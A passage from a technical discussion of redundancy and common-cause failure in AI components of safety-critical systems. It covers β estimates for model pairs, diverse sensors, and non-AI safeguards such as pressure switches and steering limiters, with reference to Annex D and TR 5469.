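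The trials would have to vary several measures together. Werling and colleagues show why in a simulated study of four influences on a car's sensors, including the car's speed and the orientation of another vehicle cutting into its lane. When they changed one influence at a time, in 100 experiments, they detected two real effects but missed the effect of orientation, because orientation made no difference at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took only 96 experiments. It revealed the effect of orientation and its interaction with speed, and the confidence intervals were about a third narrower.

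Measures of diversity could easily interact in the same way. Different training images might help little if the same rules determine the labels, and different sensors might help little if both models recognise only the pedestrians that one team thought to include. A checklist that adds points would give each measure full credit regardless of the others. Eight measures that are each present or absent make 256 combinations. Testing them all is practical for small networks but takes a lot of compute for large ones. Partial designs test fewer combinations, but they rely on the assumption that some interactions are negligible.

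The table would have to predict the overlap in pairs that played no part in setting the points. To test this, someone would fix the table, have assessors score new pairs, and only then count the joint failures. It takes roughly 200 failures of A per pair to distinguish a β of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable reliability, so bands as narrow as those in Annex D would require a lot of testing. The points are useless unless pairs with high scores overlap less than pairs with low ones, and checking that first would take less testing.

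Assessors also need facts they can verify. Developers often keep their training data secret, so an assessor may know only that two models come from different companies. If assessors had awarded points for separate suppliers, even the Google and Writer models would have earned them, though these models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Where a developer won't disclose the data, it is safer to award no points for diversity of data.

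Finally, each score would need an expiry condition, such as a new version of either model or a change in where the system operates. As soon as both models exist, the measured overlap in their failures should replace the score. Annex D does not require this, and gathering the data for valves would take years, but two models could be tested at every release.

### Three pairs compared

For two similar models, A and B, that process the same camera image, the published measurements give little reason for credit, because most put β at about a half or more. A designer who believes that a particular pair is better can test this with few observed failures. If B fails in half of the cases where A fails, the two will probably share a failure within A's first two or three. Without such a test, it is safer to treat the pair as one channel. Installing both models may still be worthwhile, for instance to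 trigger a safe stop when they disagree.

A numerical credit is easier to justify for two models with different sensors. Darkness or glare may blind the camera without affecting the radar, so at least some causes of failure affect only one channel. Two sensors of the same type don't provide this advantage, as shown by the high β for a pair of cameras feeding one detection model. Even with different sensors, the camera and radar models may share labels, a map and a definition of an obstacle. The credit should depend on failure counts from each important operating condition. If the designer wants a limit of 10% in daylight, at night and in heavy rain, each condition needs 29 failures of A with none shared, or 87 in all.

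The strongest case is a model with a simple safeguard that contains no AI. An AI model might control the flow of gas into the pressure vessel from the first section, while a separate pressure switch closes a second valve if the pressure gets too high. If the switch and its valve have a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³, and errors by the model raise the pressure dangerously once in ten years, the vessel will exceed its limit about once in 2,300 years. Existing standards cover the switch and the valve, so the designer can claim their PFD without estimating a β for the model. The designer still has to estimate or limit how often the model causes a demand. TR 5469 treats an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system as having an indirect effect on safety, so the model still needs an assessment unless the designer separates it well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

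This calculation requires the switch to be independent of the model. A switch that reads the pressure directly is much more independent than one that receives the model's estimate. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly fault-free channel can add support if the safeguard is simple enough.

However, a safeguard protects only against the errors it can detect. Suppose a tenth of the model's dangerous errors produce an explosive gas mixture at normal pressure. The pressure switch will not respond to any of them, so an accident happens about once in 96 years instead of once in 2,300. The undetected tenth limits the benefit to a factor of ten, just as a β of 10% would. Making the switch more reliable would then help very little, and the designer would do better to add a gas analyser.

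Stricter limits catch more errors but interfere with the model's work. TR 5469 warns that a simple limit on the output can restrict a model so much that the model behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. More advanced safeguards calculate which states the system can still recover from and switch to a conventional controller before the system leaves those states. These safeguards' guarantees hold only for the disturbances and control inputs that the engineers assumed.

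This approach can protect against some steering faults but not others. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which the driver couldn't control a sudden extreme turn, even with hands on the wheel. A steering limiter can prevent such turns without recognising the lane or other vehicles. It can't prevent a gentle drift out of the lane, which the designers leave the driver to correct. In a Level 3 car the driver may be looking elsewhere, so preventing a gentle drift requires a second channel that perceives the road. The designer again has to show that the two perception systems will not miss the same thing.
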